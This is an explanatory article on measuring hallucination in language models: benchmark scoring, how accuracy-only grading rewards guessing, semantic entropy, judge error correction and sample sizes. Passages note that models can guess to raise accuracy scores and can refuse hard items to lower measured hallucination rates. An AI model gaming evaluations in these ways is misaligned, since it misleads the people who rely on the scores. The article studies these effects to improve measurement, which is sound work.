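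At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) first with a Net Score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, both on the "Max, Default Fallback" setting. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

The published scores are enough to work out roughly how Carbon and Fable 5.1 divided their responses. The figures marked "about" are calculated, and rounding means that a column may not add up to exactly 100%:

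| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max, default fallback) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partially correct or abstained | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net Score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 therefore gave more correct answers, while Carbon gave far fewer wrong ones. Carbon has the higher Net Score because the metric subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. If a wrong answer did only half as much harm as a right answer did good, the penalty would be half a point, and Fable 5.1 would score very slightly higher.

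### How the rate can rise when wrong answers fall

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it can move in the opposite direction to the number of wrong answers. Suppose a developer improves a model and tests both versions on the same 100 questions:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong | 25 | 20 |
| Abstained | 25 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 25/50 = 50% | 20/30 = 67% |
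| Index | 25 | 50 |

The new version gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, yet its hallucination rate is 17 points higher. It correctly answers many questions on which the old version abstained, which removes them from the rate's denominator. The higher rate does reflect that the new version is less likely to abstain when it can't give the right answer. But a reader who took the rate to mean "how often this model makes things up" would conclude that the model had got worse.

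The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly avoids this problem. But a model can lower that share just by abstaining more, so this measure needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

A fall in the hallucination rate is easier to interpret when accuracy also rises. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in September, before version 1.1, and found a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher. Because Astra had fewer questions left to get wrong and gave wrong answers to a smaller share of them, its total number of wrong answers must have been lower by slightly more than the 45% fall in the rate.

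The denominator also affects comparisons between tests. If testers delete a question that a model always gets right, the model's accuracy and index both fall, unless every answer was right. Its hallucination rate stays the same.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A model scored only on accuracy does best by never abstaining. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, but a guess might earn a point. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on any test that marks answers right or wrong and gives abstentions no credit. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to possible answer keys, at least one answer has a positive chance of being right, and so a higher expected score than abstaining.

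"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. On its ten-point scale, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

Asking a model how confident it is doesn't separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, also reports "calibration error", which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its success rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrong, report 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero.

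They also ran an experiment to show how accuracy can discourage a safeguard. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The following shares of all questions are calculated from the published scores, so they could be off by a point or so:

| Model | Correct / wrong / abstained, without the check | Correct / wrong / abstained, with the check |
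|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. GPT-5's accuracy fell by seven points and its share of wrong answers fell by 30 points, which most users would probably consider a good trade. But anyone choosing by accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

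This supports the argument about incentives but doesn't show how much of today's guessing those incentives caused. The proof is about the strategy that earns the highest score, and developers don't always train models to maximize their score. For example, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older model.

### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

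Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model how wrong answers will affect its score. The tester picks a threshold t, the confidence above which the model should answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Here is what a model can expect to score by answering, depending on its chance of being right:

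- At 80%, it can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.
- At 75%, it can expect 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for abstaining.
- At 70%, it can expect 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

For any confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, answering raises the expected score when p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of zero, wrong answers lose nothing, so the score is ordinary accuracy. Each wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 0.5, as in the AA-Omniscience index, and nine points at 0.9.

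School exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the penalty in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the 2025 SimpleQA results would give o4-mini 24 − 225 = −201 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22 − 78 = −56. Neither model was told about such a penalty, so these scores are not quite a fair test of how well they judge the risk of answering.

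Stating the rule can change a model's behaviour enormously. In their own run of SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues first gave the questions with no scoring rule, and then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess:

| Model | Correct / wrong / abstained, no rule stated | Correct / wrong / abstained, told to guess |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% / 76.8% / 2.6% | 20.2% / 79.3% / 0.4% |
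| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% / 20.8% / 63.2% | 21.8% / 76.7% / 1.5% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini went from second place to first, so its lower accuracy without that instruction came from caution, not from knowing less. The caution was also justified, because the model was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer but on only roughly 9% of the extra ones it answered when told to guess. The instruction added about 62 answers per 100 questions, of which only about six were correct.

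The four larger models also responded to a stated penalty. The prompts offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. When the rule was equivalent to losing one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But under rules equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, all four models had negative scores. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they were badly overconfident when the penalties were this large.

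With the rule stated, the double-answer check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less impressive because the procedure was different there. Abstaining made no sense without a penalty, so each model picked the better of its two answers.

Few people give a chatbot a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that behaves well when given one may not do so on ordinary questions. An answer such as "I would guess 1962" also doesn't fit well into any of their three categories. There is also disagreement over whether developers should build penalties into their main benchmarks or report a separate score.

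### Is a wrong answer a fabrication?

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience show that an answer was wrong, but not why the model gave it. For a question answered from memory, the permitted evidence is whatever the model learned in training. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the model says 1931 when the answer is 1913. There are at least three explanations:

- **A false belief.** Several websites in the training data gave 1931, and the model learned it from them. The answer has support, although the support is wrong, so this is an ordinary error.
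- **A slip.** The model learned 1913 and usually says so, but something about this prompt led it to swap the digits. This is an ordinary error too, because the mistake can be traced to the right date.
- **A guess.** The model learned what kind of date bridges have, but nothing about this bridge. The year is a fabrication, and it would still be one if it happened to be right.

The share of wrong answers can be higher or lower than the fabrication rate. It includes false beliefs and slips, which are not fabrications, and leaves out guesses that happen to be right. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, its accuracy rose by almost six points. Some of that gain must have come from half-remembered knowledge and some from luck, but the score doesn't show how much came from each.

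Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect language models to guess often about obscure facts. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Some facts in that text, such as the birthday of a person mentioned in a single obituary, follow no pattern the model could use to work them out. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that before any further training, the model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

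The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once in the training text, many more probably never appear, and the model can only guess at those. The result holds even if the training text has no errors and includes plenty of examples of people saying "I don't know". But it assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in that text. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so the result doesn't show that wrong answers are inevitable in a finished chatbot.

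Other wrong answers come from the way a model represents what it has learned. Language models process text in chunks rather than letters, so they are prone to miscounting the letters in a word. This error is closer to misreading than to invention. Invented references are harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues note that most publications appear in many places, on CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so one would expect models to have learned them. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

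### Asking the same question several times

One way to detect a guess is to repeat the question. The 2025 version of *Why language models hallucinate* asked an open model for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn. A model that had learned a wrong date would probably have repeated it, so three different dates suggest that it was guessing.

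Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. Farquhar and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1913" and "It opened in 1913" form one group.
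3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose a tester asks about the bridge ten times:

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| The same year ten times | 0 bits |
| One year six times, another twice and two others once each | 1.57 bits |
| Five different years, twice each | 2.32 bits |

High entropy suggests a guess. Grouping answers by meaning is important because a model can word the same answer in many ways, and entropy computed from the wording alone could be high even when the answers agree.

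Farquhar and colleagues look for "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary: the model could easily have given a different one. This is close to a wrong guess as described above. They don't expect the method to catch falsehoods the model learned in training, since it will repeat those each time.

The double-answer check in Kalai and colleagues' experiment is a cheap relative of semantic entropy, with two answers instead of many. Its results on SimpleQA also give a rough idea of how consistent the models' wrong answers are. If a wrong answer survived the check, the model must have given it twice. If the check removed a right answer, the model must have failed to give that answer on the other attempt. Assuming that the models judged agreement correctly, the wrong answers divide up as follows, as shares of all questions:

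| Model | All wrong answers | Same wrong answer on both attempts | Right on the other attempt (at most) | The rest (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 7% | 23% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 13% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 3% | 7% |

The last column shows wrong answers for which the model's other attempt was a different wrong answer or an abstention. These look most like guesses, and they make up at least half of GPT-5's wrong answers. Two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers were the same on both attempts. It abstained on a third of the questions, which may have included many where its answers would have varied.

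A repeated wrong answer may still be a guess, though, because a model that knows nothing about a bridge may favour one plausible year. If it gave that year 57% of the time and scattered its other guesses, it would give the same year on both attempts about 32% of the time (0.57²). That is the share of wrong answers that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 repeated. With only two answers per question, we therefore can't tell whether a model has a firm false belief in a third of cases or a moderate preference for one guess in all of them. Ten or twenty answers would separate these possibilities much better, but would cost more.

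Sampling more answers would still not settle every case. If a model always gives 1 January for birthdays it hasn't learned, its answers to those questions have zero entropy. An ambiguous question can produce high entropy even if the model has learned all the possible answers, such as when a bridge opened, if it opened to trains in one year and to cars in another. Entropy also depends on how random the sampling is, so values from different settings are hard to compare.

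### Wrong answers from a model that knows

Repeated sampling can also reveal that a wrong answer was a slip, if the model usually gives the right one. Of Gemini 3 Pro's 28 points of wrong answers, up to 10 were on questions that it got right on the other attempt. But one right answer in two could be a lucky guess, particularly when few answers are plausible.

A stricter test first establishes what the model knows and then tries to make it answer wrongly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi and colleagues asked each question several times neutrally and treated the model as knowing the answer if it was consistently right. They then asked again in a setting likely to cause mistakes, such as a prompt that included wrong answers to other questions. If the model now failed on a question that had passed the first test, they counted this as an error despite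 knowledge.

Every model tested gave some wrong answers despite having the correct fact, though not on the same questions. A list of these errors from one model is therefore a poor test of another. The remedy also depends on whether the model has the fact. A model that lacks it needs to look it up or abstain, whereas one that has it may only need a better prompt or an adjustment to its internal activity.

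Semantic entropy can also miss errors of this kind. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al., 2025) describes cases in which a trivial change to the prompt led a model to give a wrong answer with high certainty, even though it could consistently answer the original question correctly. Sampling the altered prompt many times would make such an answer look like a false belief. A tester would have to vary the wording as well as repeat the question to discover that the model could answer correctly.

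Whether a model "knows" an answer depends on the threshold the tester sets. A model that gives the right answer nine times out of ten seems to know it, and one that never gives it seems not to, but many SimpleQA questions fall in between. If the models judged agreement correctly, Gemini 3 Pro was right on exactly one of its two attempts for about 20% of the questions, and Grok 4 for about 26%. A tester who required ten right answers out of ten would class most errors on those questions as ignorance, while one who required a single right answer would class many of them as slips.

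## How far the measurements can be trusted

A published fabrication rate depends on both the model that produced the fabrications and the detector that counted them. The detector, whether a judge model, a set of thresholds or a person, will miss some fabrications and flag some sound outputs. Three measures describe how well it does. Precision, as before, is the share of its flags that are correct. Recall (or sensitivity) is the share of fabrications that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves unflagged.

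The number of correct flags equals all flags times precision. It also equals all fabrications times recall. Setting these two products equal and dividing by the number of outputs gives

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

A detector with equal precision and recall therefore reports the right rate, even if both are 40% and most of its flags are wrong.

### Two judges on the same transcripts

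Barański and colleagues published the precision, recall and accuracy of two judges on Whisper large-v3's transcripts of the 745 test segments in HALAS, their human-labelled speech dataset. Those percentages are enough to work out roughly what each judge flagged:

| | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications flagged | 72 of 115 | 41 of 115 |
| Sound transcripts flagged | 167 of 630 | 41 of 630 |
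| Recall | 62.6% | 35.7% |
| Precision | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| Specificity | 73.5% | 93.5% |
| Reported rate | 32% | 11% |
| Reported rate / true rate | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Both columns imply a true rate near 15.5%. The counts, specificities and reported rates were calculated from the published figures and were not themselves published.

Ahmed and colleagues, who tested models with blank and wrong images, published enough data to check the formula. Their main judge had a recall of 95.7% and a precision of 60.4%, so the rate measured with it should have been 1.58 times the true rate (95.7 / 60.4). The measured rate was 39.0% and the rate based on human labels was 24.6%, a ratio of 1.59.

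The ratio of 2.1 applies only to these transcripts, because GPT-4o mini's precision would fall if fabrications were rarer. With the same recall and specificity, it would report a rate of about 27% for a recogniser whose true rate is 1% and about 37% for one whose true rate is 30%, so a thirtyfold difference would look modest.

Even an accurate judge can greatly overstate the fabrication rate when fabrications are rare. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with human labels on 1,853 answers. The judge agreed with the labels 95.3% of the time and missed fewer than 1% of the wrong answers, but it also marked 8.5% of the correct answers as wrong. In *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews and found 20 hallucinations, a rate of about 1.7%. A judge with GPT-5-mini's error rates would flag about 10% of those reviews.

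### Correcting the rate

If we know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can correct its reported rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For GPT-4o mini this gives (0.321 + 0.735 − 1) / (0.626 + 0.735 − 1) = 0.056 / 0.361, or 15.5%. The answer must be right here because the sensitivity and specificity came from the same transcripts. In practice, an evaluator measures them on a calibration set that people have labelled, then applies the correction to a larger set that only the judge has labelled.

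*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction still works if fabrications are more common in one set than in the other, as long as the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of the calibration set, and it can be wide. Suppose we calibrated GPT-4o mini on the 745 HALAS segments and then ran it on a very large number of new transcripts with the same true rate. By their variance formula, the corrected rate would be 15.5%, give or take about 9 percentage points. If people instead labelled 745 of the new transcripts, chosen at random, the margin would be under 3 points. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they examined was good enough to beat using the human labels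 directly, though one was on an easier benchmark.

The correction can also produce impossible rates. If GPT-4o mini flagged 20% of a new recogniser's transcripts, the corrected rate would be −18%. A result that far below zero suggests that the judge's specificity has changed.

If a judge has low recall, its finding no defects is weak evidence that there are none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found no defects in one set of conversations with transaction software, although its recall elsewhere was about 20%. Even with perfect specificity, a judge with that recall would report a defect rate of 10% when the true rate was 50%.

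### Judges that behave differently on another model

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found that a judge's errors can change with both its prompt and the model it is judging. A human annotator labelled 300 answers to factual questions from each of three small models. GPT-5.4 then judged the same answers with different prompts. The strict prompt counted anything missing from a short reference answer as a hallucination, while the factual prompt counted only contradictions and false claims. These are the resulting hallucination rates:

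| Model that wrote the answers | Human annotator | GPT-5.4, strict prompt | GPT-5.4, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 81.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 79.3% | 37.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 99.0% | 58.7% |

With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about three-quarters of the answers that the annotator considered sound. Strict prompts tend to penalise true details missing from the short reference. That prompt would suit summaries, where the document is the only permitted evidence, but a model answering from memory may use information outside the reference.

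The correction would not fix the strict prompt's figure for Mistral. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 passed about a third of Llama's sound answers but only 2% of Mistral's, so calibrating on Llama's answers would give Mistral a "corrected" rate of 99%. With the factual prompt, the same procedure would give about 60%, which is still 9 points too high.

A more capable judge does not necessarily solve this. With the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 was within 7 points of the human rate for all three models. GPT-5.4 was further from the human rate than any of the other six judges.

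A judge can even put two versions of one model in the wrong order. Ahmed and colleagues had people check responses from five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Compared with the untrained version, a version trained with the two stages of their method in reverse order had a lower mirage rate according to people (22.4%, down from 39.4%) but a higher one according to the judge (51.4%, up from 44.8%). The paper's appendix shows that three of the five versions change places under the human labels, although its main text says that these labels preserve the ranking.

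*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can make a comparison worse. The test used Mistral Large to judge two models' accuracy on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one correction to both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and the shared correction magnified the difference.

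Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making weaker claims when these differ between models.

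### Where people disagree

All these checks treat human labels as correct, although people also disagree with each other. Barański and colleagues' annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 on whether transcribed words had any basis in the audio. In *ClinHallu* (2026), two evaluators with medical backgrounds reached 0.82 to 0.86 when they looked for hallucinations at three stages of a model's reasoning about medical images. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators reached 0.81 on whether answers were factually correct. Ahmed and colleagues' annotators reached only 0.67 on whether a response was a mirage, partly because the sample included extra cases on which the judges had disagreed.

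Ahmed and colleagues' annotators disagreed more about wrong images than blank ones. Wrong images from another domain were almost as hard to judge as those from the same domain, with 40 and 46 disagreements in 140 responses, compared with 13 for blank images. A blank image supports no description, but with the wrong X-ray, the annotator has to decide whether "the lungs are clear" describes the X-ray the model was given or the one the user asked about.

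Garbled output is also hard to classify, because it has no support but may not make any claim that could be false. Ahmed and colleagues' judge counted it as a mirage, while the annotators gave it a separate label. When the human labels also count it as a mirage, the judge's agreement with people rises from 0.63 to 0.84, so much of the apparent error was a difference of definition.

In speech recognition, error and fabrication are hardest to tell apart when the recording is unclear. The HALAS arbitrator marked 14% of the examples as inaudible. Without knowing what the speaker said, nobody can tell whether the recogniser transcribed it wrongly or fabricated the text. Short words cause a similar problem, because an extra "the" could be fabricated or could be a breath transcribed as a word.

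Human labels are sometimes wrong. OpenAI found that people agreed with its factuality grader on 75% of claims, and that where they disagreed, the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that disagreed with a benchmark's labels on 36 of 200 claims, and its developers attributed 32 of those cases to labelling mistakes or ambiguous claims. In both studies, however, the checker's own developers decided which was right, the checker or the labels. A 25% disagreement rate is also large compared with the 4.5% of claims that OpenAI's grader marked incorrect for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

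### Detector rankings

Researchers who develop detectors often label their test answers automatically, by counting how many words an answer shares with a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much this matters by replacing the word-overlap labels with labels from GPT-4o mini. On 200 answers that three people had labelled, GPT-4o mini scored 0.72 for agreement with the human labels, compared with 0.14 for word overlap.

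The new labels changed the order of the six detectors tested. These are the AUCs for four of them on Mistral-7B's answers to real Google queries. Eigenscore and eRank use the model's internal values:

| Detector | AUC and rank, word-overlap labels | AUC and rank, GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 (1st) | 0.678 (2nd) |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 (2nd) | 0.669 (3rd) |
| Perplexity | 0.852 (3rd) | 0.584 (5th) |
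| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (4th) | 0.729 (1st) |

The paper reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, but that figure divides the drop by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31%. Answer length is a likely reason for the high original scores. Long answers share a smaller proportion of their words with a short reference, so scoring by word overlap tends to count them as wrong, and a detector that mostly responds to length will seem to work.

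The new labels in that comparison came from a judge that people had checked, not directly from people. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) comes closer to testing human labels. It corrected a benchmark's labels and removed ambiguous examples, after which four of the ten fact-checking models changed rank. Those four already had similar scores, so the corrections didn't reverse any large differences.

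*PARALLAX* (2026) found that none of 22 detectors did significantly better than chance on RAGTruth, whose labels come from human annotators. Their AUCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.57. According to the paper, high scores on other benchmarks can come from patterns in the wording of the prompts.

The best detector may also depend on the model. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), semantic entropy was the worst of four detectors on a small Llama model and the best on a small Qwen model. The detector rankings on the two models had a correlation of −0.80, but random rankings of only four detectors would give a correlation that low one time in six.

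### Rare fabrications

A model that produces no fabrications in 300 outputs may still have a fabrication rate near 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When no fabrications are found, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of outputs, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs.

When no fabrications are found, the usual plus-or-minus formula fails because it gives 0% ± 0. *KinyaMed* (2026) therefore uses exact binomial intervals, but even these assume that the detector misses nothing. A detector with GPT-4o mini's recall of 62.6% could find no fabrications in 300 outputs even if the true rate were about 1.6%.

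Telling two low rates apart takes many more outputs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses a standard approximation for the number needed. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number per system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the sample-size formula, 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, at 80%. Telling a fabrication rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 outputs from each system, while telling 10% from 5% takes about 430.

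These numbers apply only if the labels are perfect. If GPT-4o mini labeled the transcripts with its HALAS error rates, true rates of 1% and 0.5% would be measured as 26.9% and 26.7%. Detecting the difference between those measured rates would take more than 900,000 transcripts per system.

### Outputs from the same recording

The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent. Segments of one recording share a speaker, a microphone and background noise, so if a recogniser invents words in one segment, it is more likely to do so in the next. Claims from the same document have a similar problem. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard adjustment, known as the design effect:

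design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of outputs per recording, and ρ measures how alike outputs from the same recording are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different recordings, and 1 if they are identical. Suppose a test has 47 recordings with 100 segments each, and ρ is only 0.05. The design effect is 5.95, so the 4,700 segments give about as much information as 790 independent ones. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5% would then take about 28,000 segments per system. Adding recordings helps much more than adding segments from the same recordings.

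Ignoring clustering makes results look too certain. In simulations for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), accounting for clustering made standard errors about 1.4 to 2.1 times as large, which is equivalent to having between a half and a quarter as much data.

One solution is to resample whole recordings or documents instead of individual outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with reviews of 82 scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small calibration set. They then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With few recordings, clustered standard errors tend to be too small, and GYROval cites about 50 groups as the usual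 minimum.

### Tests built from hard cases

Researchers often select difficult inputs because a random sample would contain too few fabrications to study. The measured rate depends on which inputs they select. Across HALAS, annotators found hallucinations in 23.8% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts. The rate was only about 15.5% in the test portion, from which Barański and colleagues had removed very short clips. Neither figure estimates how often the model hallucinates on ordinary earnings calls.

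*Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, distinguishes errors that models make in normal use from errors that researchers provoke or write themselves. A benchmark of provoked errors overrepresents the kind that its method produces, and a detector that finds errors written by researchers may miss those that models make in normal use.

A selected sample can still give a fair estimate if every output had some known chance of selection. Ahmed and colleagues included extra responses on which their judges disagreed, then weighted each group of responses to correct for this when they estimated the human mirage rates. That correction isn't possible with HALAS, because its researchers took segments only from the top of a list ranked by disagreement, so segments further down had no chance of selection. Adding even a small random sample of those segments would have allowed an estimate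 for all the calls.

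## Reporting fabrication beside accuracy

When a model has the evidence, testers can report fabrication beside accuracy by classifying each output as correct, an ordinary error, a fabrication or an abstention. When testers have removed the evidence, they count how often the model fabricates.

Suppose two invented models, X and Y, each answer 900 questions about documents they have and 100 about documents that the testers left out:

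| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **With the document (900 items)** | | |
| Correct | 810 (90.0%) | 792 (88.0%) |
| Ordinary error | 45 (5.0%) | 81 (9.0%) |
| Fabrication | 27 (3.0%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Abstention | 18 (2.0%) | 24 (2.7%) |
| **Without the document (100 items)** | | |
| Fabrication | 60 (60%) | 5 (5%) |

X is more accurate than Y (90% against 88%) and gives fewer wrong answers when it has the document (72 against 84). But X fabricates nine times as often as Y with the document and twelve times as often without it.

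The accuracy gap could also be due to chance. If the items are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about one point in Y's favour to five in X's. The gap between 27 fabrications and 3 is much too large to be due to chance, provided the labels are right. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would be choosing between X and Y based on the less certain difference.

Short answers need only one label each. A summary or transcript can contain both a misreading and a fabrication, so testers should label its claims or passages separately. For long outputs, they should also report how much of the source is covered, because a summary with no fabrications may leave out most of the document.

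Serious mistakes should be counted separately because some ordinary errors do more harm than some fabrications. Suppose assessors grade a third of each model's fabrications and a fifth of its ordinary errors as serious. X then has 18 serious mistakes with the document (9 of each kind) and Y has about 17 (1 fabrication and 16 ordinary errors). The models make almost the same number of serious mistakes, although X fabricates far more.

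### What a hallucination rate divides by

X could have a published "hallucination rate" of 0.3%, 3%, 60% or 80%, all from the results above. For the row on claims, suppose that every answer makes ten claims and every fabrication is a single claim:

| Divided by | Question it answers | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items with evidence | How often does a request lead to a fabrication? | 27/900 = 3.0% | 3/900 = 0.3% |
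| Responses, leaving out abstentions | How often does an answer contain a fabrication? | 27/882 = 3.1% | 3/876 = 0.3% |
| Claims | How much of what the model states is fabricated? | 27/8,820 = 0.3% | 3/8,760 = 0.03% |
| Answers that are not correct | When the model doesn't give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one? | 72/90 = 80% | 84/108 = 78% |
| Items without evidence | How often does the model invent an answer when it has nothing to go on? | 60/100 = 60% | 5/100 = 5% |

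The 80% and 78% come from the AA-Omniscience formula, which counts wrong answers of every kind. X and Y look nearly the same because the formula counts Y's many ordinary errors the same way as X's fabrications.

Readers can easily confuse the error rate per claim with the error rate per response. The fast version of GPT-5 got 9.6% of claims wrong, which the news article *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) took to mean that roughly one in ten responses could contain hallucinations. With about 6.5 claims per response, about 48% of responses would contain at least one incorrect claim if errors were independent. Errors often cluster, so the real share was probably lower.

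Measuring fabrications as a share of responses also means that a model can lower its rate by refusing hard items. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, has models summarise articles and divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of articles summarised. It publishes an "answer rate" beside the result because refusing difficult articles might keep a model's hallucination rate low.

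Refusing to answer can substantially lower a model's measured hallucination rate. In August 2025, Vectara listed Kimi-K2-Instruct with a hallucination rate of 1.1% and an answer rate of 89.5%. In the worst case, where the model would have hallucinated on every article it skipped, attempting them all would have raised its rate to 11.5%. The refusals may have had nothing to do with difficulty, however. For the harder test that replaced this one, Vectara left models with answer rates below 95% out of its chart of the best 25. A model on the chart could still avoid up to five percentage points of hallucination by refusing, which is more than the leader's rate of 3.3%.

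Short output is harder to guard against. Vectara's prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length but sets no minimum, so a model could write one safe sentence. Vectara also publishes the average summary length, which would reveal extremely short summaries but not whether summaries of normal length include the essential facts.

### Putting a cost on each kind of mistake

To choose between X and Y, a buyer has to decide how bad a fabrication is compared with an ordinary error. Let an ordinary error cost 1, a fabrication *c* and an abstention *a*. On the 900 items with evidence, the total costs are

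X: 45 + 27*c* + 18*a*

Y: 81 + 3*c* + 24*a*

If abstentions have no penalty, Y is better when 24*c* is more than 36, so when a fabrication counts for more than 1.5 ordinary errors. If an abstention counts as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point rises to 1.75.

Publishing the break-even point avoids much of the argument about weights. A hospital that thinks a fabrication is three times as bad as a misreading and a law firm that thinks it is ten times as bad can both choose Y. They only need to agree that a fabrication is more than 1.75 times as bad.

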